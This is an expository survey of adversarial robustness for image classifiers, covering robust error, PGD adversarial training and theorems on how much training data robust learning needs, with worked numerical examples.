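# The data and accuracy costs of adversarially robust learning

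## Standard error, robust error and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. The subject drew wide attention after 2013, when researchers found that networks that classify ordinary photographs well will often misclassify a photograph after a change too small for a person to see. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and simpler models are also vulnerable to them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, each in the direction that was worst for the classifier, it misclassified 99%, although people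 can still read digits altered that much.

Making a model accurate under attack as well as on average could require more training examples, a larger model or more computation. It could also reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Two ways of counting errors

A classifier $h$ takes an input $x$ and returns a label. Pairs of an input and its correct label, $(x,y)$, come from some distribution $D$. The standard error of $h$ is the share of fresh, unaltered inputs that it gets wrong:

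$$\mathrm{err}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq y\big].$$

To define an error under attack, one has to say what the attacker may do. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write $U(x)$ for the perturbation set, the altered versions of $x$ from which the adversary may choose. The robust error is the share of fresh inputs for which at least one member of that set fools the classifier:

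$$\mathrm{err}_U(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{some } z\in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq y\big].$$

Standard accuracy is one minus the standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. The robust error is at least as large as the standard error if $U(x)$ contains $x$, and the two are equal if $U(x)$ contains only $x$. The adversary acts only at test time and does not alter the training examples. The label $y$ stays fixed as $z$ varies, which makes sense only if no permitted change alters the true label.

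Most work therefore takes $U(x)$ to be a small ball around $x$. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every $z$ with $\max_i|z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$, so the adversary may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ ball contains every $z$ with $\sqrt{\sum_i(z_i-x_i)^2}\le\varepsilon$, which limits the overall size of the change but lets the adversary put all of it in a single coordinate.

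A computer stores a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 brightness values from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 per pixel, a common choice, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An adversary who moves all 3,072 values by the full 8 levels ends up at an $\ell_2$ distance of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$ from the original. An adversary limited to an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 could not move that far, but could change a single value by 127 levels. The set of images within either radius leaves out some changes that keep a picture recognizable. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), mentions small rotations and shifts of the whole image as natural perturbations that such sets miss.

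### The robust margin of a linear classifier

For linear classifiers the worst point in the ball has a formula. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum, $h(x)=\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x)$, where the labels are $+1$ and $-1$. The margin $y(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the answer is right. Let an $\ell_\infty$ adversary add a perturbation $\delta$ with every $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$. The margin becomes

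$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y(w\cdot x)+\sum_i y\,w_i\delta_i .$$

The terms of the sum do not interact, so the adversary can minimize them one at a time. The lowest value of $y\,w_i\delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, which the adversary gets by choosing $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Adding up,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_i|w_i| .$$

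The classifier stays correct under every permitted change to $x$ when its margin exceeds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. By the same argument, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality replacing the term-by-term step, an $\ell_2$ adversary can reduce the margin by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$.

We can check the formula with a three-coordinate example. Let $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $x=(0.3,-0.2,0.4)$ and $y=+1$. The margin is $0.6+0.2+0.2=1$, and $\|w\|_1=3.5$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a worst-case margin of $1-0.35=0.65$. The worst perturbation, $(-0.1,+0.1,-0.1)$, changes $x$ to $(0.2,-0.1,0.3)$, which has the same margin, $0.4+0.1+0.15=0.65$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the worst-case input is $(0,0.1,0.1)$, the margin is $-0.05$, and the predicted label flips. The worst-case margin is zero at $\varepsilon=1/3.5\approx0.29$.

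The formula also explains how invisible changes do damage. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the weights have average size $m$ over $n$ coordinates, the adversary can shift the score by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with $n$ while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. For 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the shift is about 0.96. Random noise that moves each value up or down by the same 8/255 typically shifts the score by only 0.017, because the pluses and minuses mostly cancel. By choosing the signs, the adversary makes the shift larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.

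With more than two classes, each class $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. An adversary can then reduce the difference between the scores of the correct class $y$ and another class $y'$ by up to $\varepsilon\|w_{y'}-w_y\|_1$. This term appears in the error bounds in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018).

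### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ small on average. Adversarial training puts the adversary inside the average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as a min–max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x+\delta\in U(x)}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

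The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss of a fixed model, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization changes the model to reduce this worst-case loss. Counting robust errors on the training sample, instead of averaging a smooth loss over the distribution, turns the objective into robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the model in a class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates RERM, using a loss suited to gradient-based optimization and a search that may miss the worst perturbation.

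For linear models, the worst-case perturbation has an exact formula, so adversarial training doesn't need to search for it. The logistic regression loss is $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x)})$, where $y(w\cdot x)$ is the margin. The perturbation reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the adversarial loss is $\log(1+e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x)})$. This resembles adding a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, except that the penalty is inside the logarithm and its effect fades once the margin is large.

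A deep network offers no such formula, and its loss has many separate local maxima inside the ball. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss here. From a random point in the ball it repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\Big(x^t+s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step moves every coordinate by the step size $s$ in the direction given by the gradient for raising the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ brings back any point that has left the perturbation set. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the projection clips each coordinate to its allowed range. For example, a pixel that started at 120 with a budget of 8 cannot go above 128, so a further upward step from 128 leaves it there. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$, which finds the worst perturbation exactly for a linear classifier but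 is often a poor approximation for a network.

At each training step, the program draws a batch of examples, attacks each one with PGD against the current parameters, and updates the parameters with the gradient of the loss at the attacked inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this update if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds strictly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. Random noise cannot replace the attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of size $\varepsilon$ on every pixel, it still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong. The same kind of model trained on single-step attacks got 17.9% wrong, though only against single-step attacks.

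On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against seven-step PGD attacks with step size 2 and $\varepsilon=8$, which is the budget of the example above if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The longer attack therefore turned a correct answer into a wrong one for roughly 415 images in every 1,000. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack with the same budget may succeed where a weaker one failed. Here the bound may be fairly tight. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses clustered closely, and they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not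 do much better. They could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

The inner maximization also describes situations with no attacker, such as optimizing a proxy. A proxy is a learned measure that people optimize in place of the thing it is meant to measure. One example is a reward model, which scores an AI system's answers during training. An optimizer searching for high proxy scores works like PGD on a classifier, because both hold the learned function fixed and move the input to wherever the output is greatest, even if that output is a mistake. Suppose a proxy is accurate except on one candidate in a thousand, which it rates above all the rest. A random candidate has a 0.1% chance of being misrated, but the top scorer among 1,000 random candidates has a 63% chance, since $1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$. The analogy is imperfect because an adversary has to stay inside $U(x)$, where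 the right answer does not change, while an optimizer can move the input anywhere, and the true value changes as the input moves.

### How many examples a learner needs

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given probability. In the standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner's output must have error at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the draw of the sample. (Learning theorists usually write $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but work on attacks uses those letters for the perturbation.) The same number of examples must suffice for every data distribution, so the guarantee is a distribution-free bound.

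The target depends on a class $H$ of classifiers that serves as the benchmark. In the realizable case some member of $H$ has robust error zero, and the learner must get down to $\alpha$. In the agnostic case there may be no such member, and the learner must come within $\alpha$ of the best one:

$$\mathrm{err}_U(\hat h)\le\inf_{h\in H}\mathrm{err}_U(h)+\alpha .$$

Thresholds on a line illustrate both cases. Each classifier in this class answers $+1$ at or above some number $t$ and $-1$ below it, and the adversary can move an input by up to $r$ in either direction. In the realizable case, some threshold $t^*$ classifies every input correctly despite these moves, so every positive input lies at $t^*+r$ or higher and every negative one lies below $t^*-r$. Suppose the learner sets its threshold at the smallest positive training example minus $r$. It can then fail only on positive inputs between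 $t^*+r$ and that example. This interval has probability greater than $\alpha$ only if all $m$ training examples missed a region of probability $\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m\le e^{-\alpha m}$. So $\ln(1/\beta)/\alpha$ examples are enough to keep the robust error at or below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, that is 93 examples. The bound doesn't depend on $r$, so robustness requires no extra data in this small problem.

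The classes are now closer together, with half the probability on a negative input at 0.45 and half on a positive input at 0.55, and $r=0.1$. The threshold 0.5 has zero standard error, but its robust error is 100% because the adversary can move either input across it. No classifier has robust error below 50%, because the point 0.5 lies in both perturbation sets and any label it receives is wrong for one of them. The same data are therefore realizable for standard learning but agnostic for robust learning. A threshold at 0.3 achieves 50% robust error by labeling both inputs and all their perturbations positive, but its standard error is also 50%.

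How rich a class is also matters. VC dimension measures this as the size of the largest set of points that the class's members can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. In standard learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and picking the member with the fewest errors on the sample is then enough to learn it.

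That recipe is a proper learner, meaning that it must return a member of the class. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of members. For example, in the class of intervals, each classifier answers $+1$ inside its interval and $-1$ outside. A majority vote among $[0,5]$, $[0,1]$ and $[4,5]$ is positive on $[0,1]$ and $[4,5]$ and negative in between, which no single interval can match. Proper learners are enough for standard learning, but robust learning sometimes requires an improper one. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that improper learners can learn robustly but proper learners cannot.

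### Where the cost might fall

Researchers disagree about whether robust learning requires more data or lower standard accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that it needs more data than standard learning for a simple Gaussian data model. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over distributions it needs no more data, up to a constant factor. The two theorems are compatible because standard learning can be far easier on a particular distribution than on the hardest one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that robustness can reduce standard accuracy, and gave an example in which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, however much data there is. Others hold that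 robustness need not reduce accuracy, and that the losses seen in practice come from finite samples and the training methods. Other researchers focus on model size and computation. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks, which learned their task well enough under ordinary training, predicted one fixed class for every input when trained against PGD. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because every update has to wait for an attack to finish.

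## The view that robust learning needs more data

A model may need more training data to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. Schmidt and colleagues proved the central theorem behind this view. They described a simple data distribution on which one training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows with the input dimension, whichever learning algorithm is used. A nearly perfect robust classifier exists for this distribution, so the only difficulty is finding it from a limited sample.

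### Two Gaussian clouds

The data come in two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x=y\,\theta^*+\sigma g .$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know, $g$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. One cloud is centred on $\theta^*$ and the other on $-\theta^*$. Schmidt and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$, as it does, for example, when each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$.

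Multiplying a training input by its label turns it into a noisy copy of $\theta^*$, whichever class it came from. The learner averages these copies and uses the result as the weight vector of a linear classifier:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i .$$

Each weight is then the corresponding coordinate of $\theta^*$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On a fresh example, the margin $y(w\cdot x)$ is normally distributed with mean $w\cdot\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$.

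Suppose $n=1$ and $\sigma$ is well above 1. The mean of the margin is close to $d$, because the noise in $w$ mostly cancels when multiplied by $\theta^*$. The length of $w$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the standard deviation of the margin is about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. The mean is therefore about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$ standard deviations above zero, so the standard error is about $\Phi(-\sqrt d/\sigma^2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is below 1% when $\sigma$ is at most about $0.66\,d^{1/4}$. A single coordinate is almost useless because its noise is much larger than its signal, but over $d$ coordinates the total signal grows in proportion to $d$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

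An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can reduce the margin by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The adversary benefits from the same accumulation, because $\|w\|_1$ sums the absolute values of the weights, so the noise in them adds up without canceling.

### The arithmetic for a million dimensions

Let $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, and let every coordinate of $\theta^*$ be $\pm1$. With one training example, each weight is $\pm1$ plus noise with standard deviation 20. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{10^6(1+400)}\approx20{,}025$, so the margin has mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation $20\times20{,}025\approx400{,}500$. The mean is 2.50 standard deviations above zero, so the standard classification error is $\Phi(-2.50)\approx0.6\%$.

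For the robust error we also need $\|w\|_1$. If the noise in each weight has size $s$, the average absolute value of a weight is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-1/(2s^2)}+2\Phi(1/s)-1 .$$

For $s=20$ this is 15.98, so the adversary can reduce the margin by $0.25\times15.98$ million, or 3.99 million, which leaves a mean of $-2.99$ million. That is about 7.5 standard deviations below zero, so the adversary succeeds on practically every input.

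With 25 examples, the noise in each weight falls to $20/\sqrt{25}=4$, and the average absolute weight falls to 3.29. The adversary now lowers the mean by 823,000, to 177,000. The standard deviation falls to $20\times\sqrt{10^6(1+16)}\approx82{,}500$, so the mean is 2.15 standard deviations above zero and the robust error is $\Phi(-2.15)\approx1.6\%$. The table also includes two sample sizes in between.

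| Training examples | Noise in each weight | Mean margin under attack | Standard deviation | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −2,994,000 | 400,500 | 0.6% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 6.3 | −277,000 | 128,100 | below 0.01% | 98% |
| 16 | 5 | −17,000 | 102,000 | below 0.01% | 57% |
| 25 | 4 | 177,000 | 82,500 | below 0.01% | 1.6% |

A learner who knew $\theta^*$ could use it as the weight vector. The margin under attack would then average 750,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, so errors would almost never happen.

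Again, random noise of the same size does little harm. It typically moves the score of the one-example classifier by about 5,000, which is 0.5% of its mean margin. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a related theorem. For a specially constructed class of classifiers, the sample complexity can drop to that of standard learning if the learner is allowed to fail on a small share of the perturbations of each input.

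### How the requirement grows

The break-even point near 16 examples follows from a short calculation. While noise dominates the weights, their average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the attacked margin is positive on average when $\varepsilon$ times this value is below 1. This requires

$$n>\frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 ,$$

which is 16 for the numbers above. One example gives good standard accuracy for noise up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$, so $\sigma^2$ can be as large as a constant times $\sqrt d$. At that noise level, averaging needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples.

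Schmidt and colleagues prove a bound of this form. If $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and $\varepsilon$ lies between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, then $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples give the averaging classifier a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability. For smaller $\varepsilon$, one example is enough. The constants are loose: for a million dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the theorem's guarantee needs 4,000 examples and noise below 1, whereas the direct calculation gives 1.6% robust error from 25 examples at noise 20.

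### Why no algorithm escapes

The lower bound shows that no method, whether averaging or a cleverer one, can learn robustly from a single example. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of $\theta^*$ from a standard normal distribution and let the learner know this, which can only help it. They then work out what any learner could know about $\theta^*$ after $n$ examples.

Write $\bar z$ for the average of the label-corrected examples $y_ix_i$. Since the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the posterior distribution of $\theta^*$ is Gaussian too, with mean

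$$\mu=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

and variance $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n)$ in every coordinate. A fresh positive input is $\theta^*$ plus noise. Given the training data, its distribution is therefore a round Gaussian centred on $\mu$, and that of a fresh negative input is the same Gaussian centred on $-\mu$.

The adversary now subtracts $\mu$ from every positive input and adds $\mu$ to every negative one. Both classes end up with the same distribution, a Gaussian centred on the origin. Any classifier, linear or not, divides the space into a region $A_+$ where it answers $+1$ and a region $A_-$ where it answers $-1$. If $P_0$ is the common distribution, the classifier's error on the shifted inputs is

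$$\tfrac12P_0(A_-)+\tfrac12P_0(A_+)=\tfrac12 .$$

This is no better than guessing. The attack is allowed whenever every coordinate of $\mu$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the expected robust error is at least half the probability that this condition holds.

It remains to find out how large $\mu$ is. Before anyone sees the sample, each coordinate of $\bar z$ has variance $1+\sigma^2/n$, so each coordinate of $\mu$ has variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$. The largest of $d$ standard normal numbers, in absolute value, is below $2\sqrt{2\log d}$ with probability at least $1-1/d$. Putting these together, the shift fits inside the perturbation set with at least that probability if

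$$n\le\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

and the expected robust error is then at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. With $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the limit is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. It differs from the upper bound only by the logarithm, which enters because the adversary's shift has to fit in its largest coordinate and not merely in a typical one.

The argument puts no limit on the learner's computing power. It also needs only a weak adversary, who computes one shift per class from the training data without looking at the classifier and uses the same shifts against every learner. The same bound therefore applies without an adversary if the two class means move by up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate between training and use.

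For moderate dimensions, though, the theorem is weak. With a million dimensions, noise 20 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, its lower bound on robust error is 29% after one example and essentially zero after two, so it does not establish that the 25 examples in the table are necessary. The bound is stronger for larger $d$. At $d=10^{10}$, with the noise scaled up to 200 so that one example still gives 0.6% standard error, no learner with 13 examples can achieve robust accuracy better than chance.

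The bound is also an average over random values of $\theta^*$, so every algorithm does badly for some $\theta^*$, but an algorithm could still do well for the one that occurs in practice. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this could offer a way around their result on real images if designers build correct prior knowledge into the model, as they already do to some extent with convolutional networks. Real images might also have less noise than the theorem assumes.

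### Binary data, where the gap disappears

Schmidt and colleagues built a second data model in which robust learning needs no extra data. In this Bernoulli model, $\theta^*$ is again a vector of $+1$s and $-1$s, and so is every input. Each coordinate of an input equals $y\theta^*_i$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$ and $-y\theta^*_i$ otherwise. One training example again gives at most 1% standard error, provided $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. For a million coordinates, the proof covers $\tau=0.039$, which means each coordinate equals $y\theta^*_i$ only about 54% of the time.

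Linear classifiers have the same problem here as with the Gaussian clouds. Even with $w=\theta^*$, the average margin is $2\tau d$ and the adversary can reduce it by $\varepsilon d$, so the classifier starts to fail once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2\tau$ (0.078 in this example). Beyond $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it was trained on. For smaller perturbations, a robust linear classifier can exist, but learning it takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ examples. Since the interesting values of $\varepsilon$ are around $\tau$, and $\tau$ is around $d^{-1/4}$, the requirement is again about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples.

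The learner can remove the problem with one nonlinear step, replacing every coordinate by its sign before applying the linear classifier. An adversary with $\varepsilon<1$ can push a coordinate from $+1$ down to, say, 0.01, but cannot change its sign. Taking signs therefore restores the original input exactly, and the robust error equals the standard error. One training example is then enough for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

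Standard learning is equally easy in the two models, but the number of examples needed for robust learning differs by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The number needed for standard accuracy is thus a poor guide to the number needed for robust accuracy, which depends on whether the data have a structure that lets a classifier undo the perturbation and whether the class of models can express that operation. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe the need for extra data in the Gaussian model as specific to its distribution.

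### Experiments with fewer training images

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three image datasets to see whether real images behave like the Gaussian clouds or like the binary vectors. MNIST contains handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. CIFAR-10 contains the small colour photographs introduced earlier. SVHN contains more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, enough to see accuracy level off as the training set grows.

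They drew each subset at random with equal shares of every class, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. On each subset they trained some networks ordinarily and others against PGD with various radii, then tested all of them with a 20-step PGD attack. For each subset and attack strength, they recorded the best result over training radii and model sizes, so that the curves would depend more on the amount of data than on the settings of a single run.

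On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took substantially more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The results on MNIST followed the Bernoulli model. With a fixed thresholding layer in place of its first layer, the network needed far fewer images to become robust. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the thresholding layer alone brought robustness close to the best then known. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as expected for photographs with many intermediate shades.

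When models were trained on the full datasets, robust test accuracy on MNIST was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%. The network had enough capacity to be robust on the training images, but that robustness did not carry over to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images, may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

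The 47% figure was the best published result in 2018. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares models at the same radius of 8/255 and finds robust accuracies between 27% and 64%, so the best still fail on more than a third of the images.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem is for its own model. A learning curve shows how many images one family of methods needs, and another method might need fewer. Too little data would produce a large robust generalization gap (robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy), but so could a training procedure that fits the sample badly.

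### Other norms and other measures of complexity

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) extended the Gaussian analysis to perturbations in any norm and to clouds of any shape. The best adversary moves the two class means toward each other as far as the perturbation limit allows, which leaves an ordinary classification problem with closer clouds. For round clouds with noise 1 and means at a distance $m$ from the origin, an $\ell_2$ adversary reduces $m$ to $m-\varepsilon$. The error in excess of the best achievable then shrinks roughly like $e^{-(m-\varepsilon)^2/2}\,d/n$, compared with $e^{-m^2/2}\,d/n$ without an adversary. If $m=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$, robust learning needs about $e^{(9-4)/2}\approx12$ times as many examples to reach the same excess error. Depending on $m$ and $\varepsilon$, this factor ranges from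 a constant to an exponential in $d$. Dan and colleagues also cite work in which unlabeled examples replace the extra labeled ones.

They also found that the averaging classifier approaches the best standard classifier as the sample grows, which need not be the best robust one. In an example with 50 dimensions, noise 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and a mean with first coordinate 1.1 and all others 0.1, the adversary can cancel the 49 small coordinates. The best robust classifier therefore ignores them and has a robust error of 16%. The averaging classifier keeps using them, and its robust error levels off at 20%, however many examples it receives.

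Yin and colleagues approached the question through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs on the training inputs and so limits how far test error can exceed training error. For linear classifiers with $\|w\|_p\le W$, an $\ell_\infty$ adversary adds a term of order

$$\varepsilon W\,\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

The term comes from the adversary's $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, because $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $Wd^{1/q}$ under this constraint and an average of $n$ random signs is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. The factor $d^{1/q}$ is $\sqrt d$ (about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image) when the constraint limits the Euclidean length of the weights ($p=2$), and 1 when it limits $\|w\|_1$ itself. In their experiments on MNIST, a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ reduced the robust generalization gap.

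The evidence is less clear for deep networks. Yin and colleagues proved that a dependence on $\sqrt d$ also appears for networks when only the product of the layers' spectral norms is constrained. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) constrains each layer and derives an upper bound on the robust generalization gap. This bound matches the best standard bound of its kind, except that it uses the largest length of a perturbed input instead of an ordinary one. A CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness has a length of about 28, and a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel adds at most 1.74, so the bound barely changes. By this measure, attacked networks are hardly more complex than ordinary ones, which makes the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 harder to attribute to complexity. But the standard and robust bounds are both upper limits, and the true gaps can differ much more than the limits do.

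### Classes with space between them

Gaussian classes overlap, at least in their tails, and this overlap matters to the proofs. In Dan and colleagues' results, the gap between robust and standard learning depends on the best possible robust error being larger than the best possible standard error. In many real tasks, the classes are well separated and both errors could in principle be zero. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) asked whether a gap remains in that case in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*.

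Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider data on which some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius $r$. They also require the data to be easy for standard learning, meaning that its diameter is at most a constant $\rho$ times the Euclidean margin. A classical result then shows that the maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, has an expected standard error of order $\rho^2/n$, which does not depend on the dimension $d$. For robust learning, they prove that for every learner that outputs linear classifiers and every $n$, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least of order $d/n$. The proof holds for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$.

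The hard distributions consist of $d$ parallel line segments. On each segment, negative inputs fill one end and positive inputs the other, with a gap between them whose position the learner doesn't know. The boundary can cross each gap anywhere without losing standard accuracy. But the gaps are only just wide enough for robustness at radius $r$, so a robust boundary must cross each one at its midpoint, and the learner must in effect estimate $d$ separate positions. With $n$ examples, each segment receives about $n/d$ of them, and the example nearest the gap is typically about a fraction $d/n$ of the segment's length away from it. Misplacing the boundary by that much leaves a share of inputs of order $d/n$ vulnerable to the adversary.

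Doubling the dimension therefore doubles the data needed for robust accuracy but does not change the amount needed for standard accuracy. The rate $d/n$ is also the usual one for linear classifiers on their hardest distributions. Separation between the classes makes standard learning easier than in those cases, but it does not help robust learning when the adversary can remove all of it.

The gap closes again when the classes lie further apart than robustness requires. The robust margin, $\gamma_r$, is the distance from the best separating hyperplane to the classes after every input is replaced by its whole perturbation set. It is zero in the hard distributions. When it is positive, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a version of the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. For each training example with label $y$, the learner finds the perturbed input $z$ that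 is worst for the current weights $w$. If $w$ misclassifies $z$, the learner replaces $w$ with $w+yz$.

The classical argument for the perceptron limits the number of corrections. Suppose that the best hyperplane passes through the origin, that $u$ is the unit vector perpendicular to it, and that no perturbed input is longer than $R$. Each correction raises $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma_r$. It raises $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $R^2$, because corrections happen only when $y(w\cdot z)\le0$. After $k$ corrections,

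$$k\gamma_r\le w\cdot u\le\|w\|_2\le R\sqrt k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\frac{R^2}{\gamma_r^2}.$$

Every training example is new to the learner when it arrives, so the robust error averaged over the run is at most $R^2/(\gamma_r^2n)$ in expectation. With $R=10$ and $\gamma_r=1$, the learner makes at most 100 corrections, and 10,000 examples guarantee an expected average error of at most 1%. If a larger perturbation radius reduces $\gamma_r$ to 0.1 while $R$ stays about the same, the same guarantee requires about a million examples.

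The formula no longer includes the dimension $d$, but $R$ can depend on it. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of $r$ per coordinate can lengthen an input by $r\sqrt d$, so the number of examples needed stays the same in higher dimensions only if the robust margin grows along with $R$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extended the algorithm, but not the lower bound, to kernel classifiers, which are linear in a space of features computed from the input. The number of examples needed again depends on the margin left in that space after perturbation.

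## The view that robustness adds no data cost in the worst case

The Gaussian and separated-data theorems compare standard and robust learning on distributions where standard learning is easy. The comparison changes when the same number of examples must suffice for every distribution, because standard learning also needs many examples on the hardest ones. Two papers from 2026 settled this case by proving that, for any class of classifiers and any perturbation set, robust learning on the hardest distribution takes no more examples than standard learning, up to a constant factor. However, the learner may have to return a vote among many models, because a learner that returns a single model from the class can fail no matter how much data it gets.

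In robust PAC learning, the learner knows the class $H$ and the perturbation set $U(x)$ of every input, but not the distribution. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of $H$. Standard learning is the special case in which $U(x)$ contains only $x$, so a guarantee that holds for every perturbation set cannot beat the standard rates. Until 2026, no one knew how much worse than those rates the robust rates had to be.

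### Why a single model can fail

In standard learning, picking the classifier with the fewest training errors works because every classifier's training error is close to its true error when the VC dimension is finite and the sample is large enough. Montasser and colleagues showed that this guarantee can fail under attack, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

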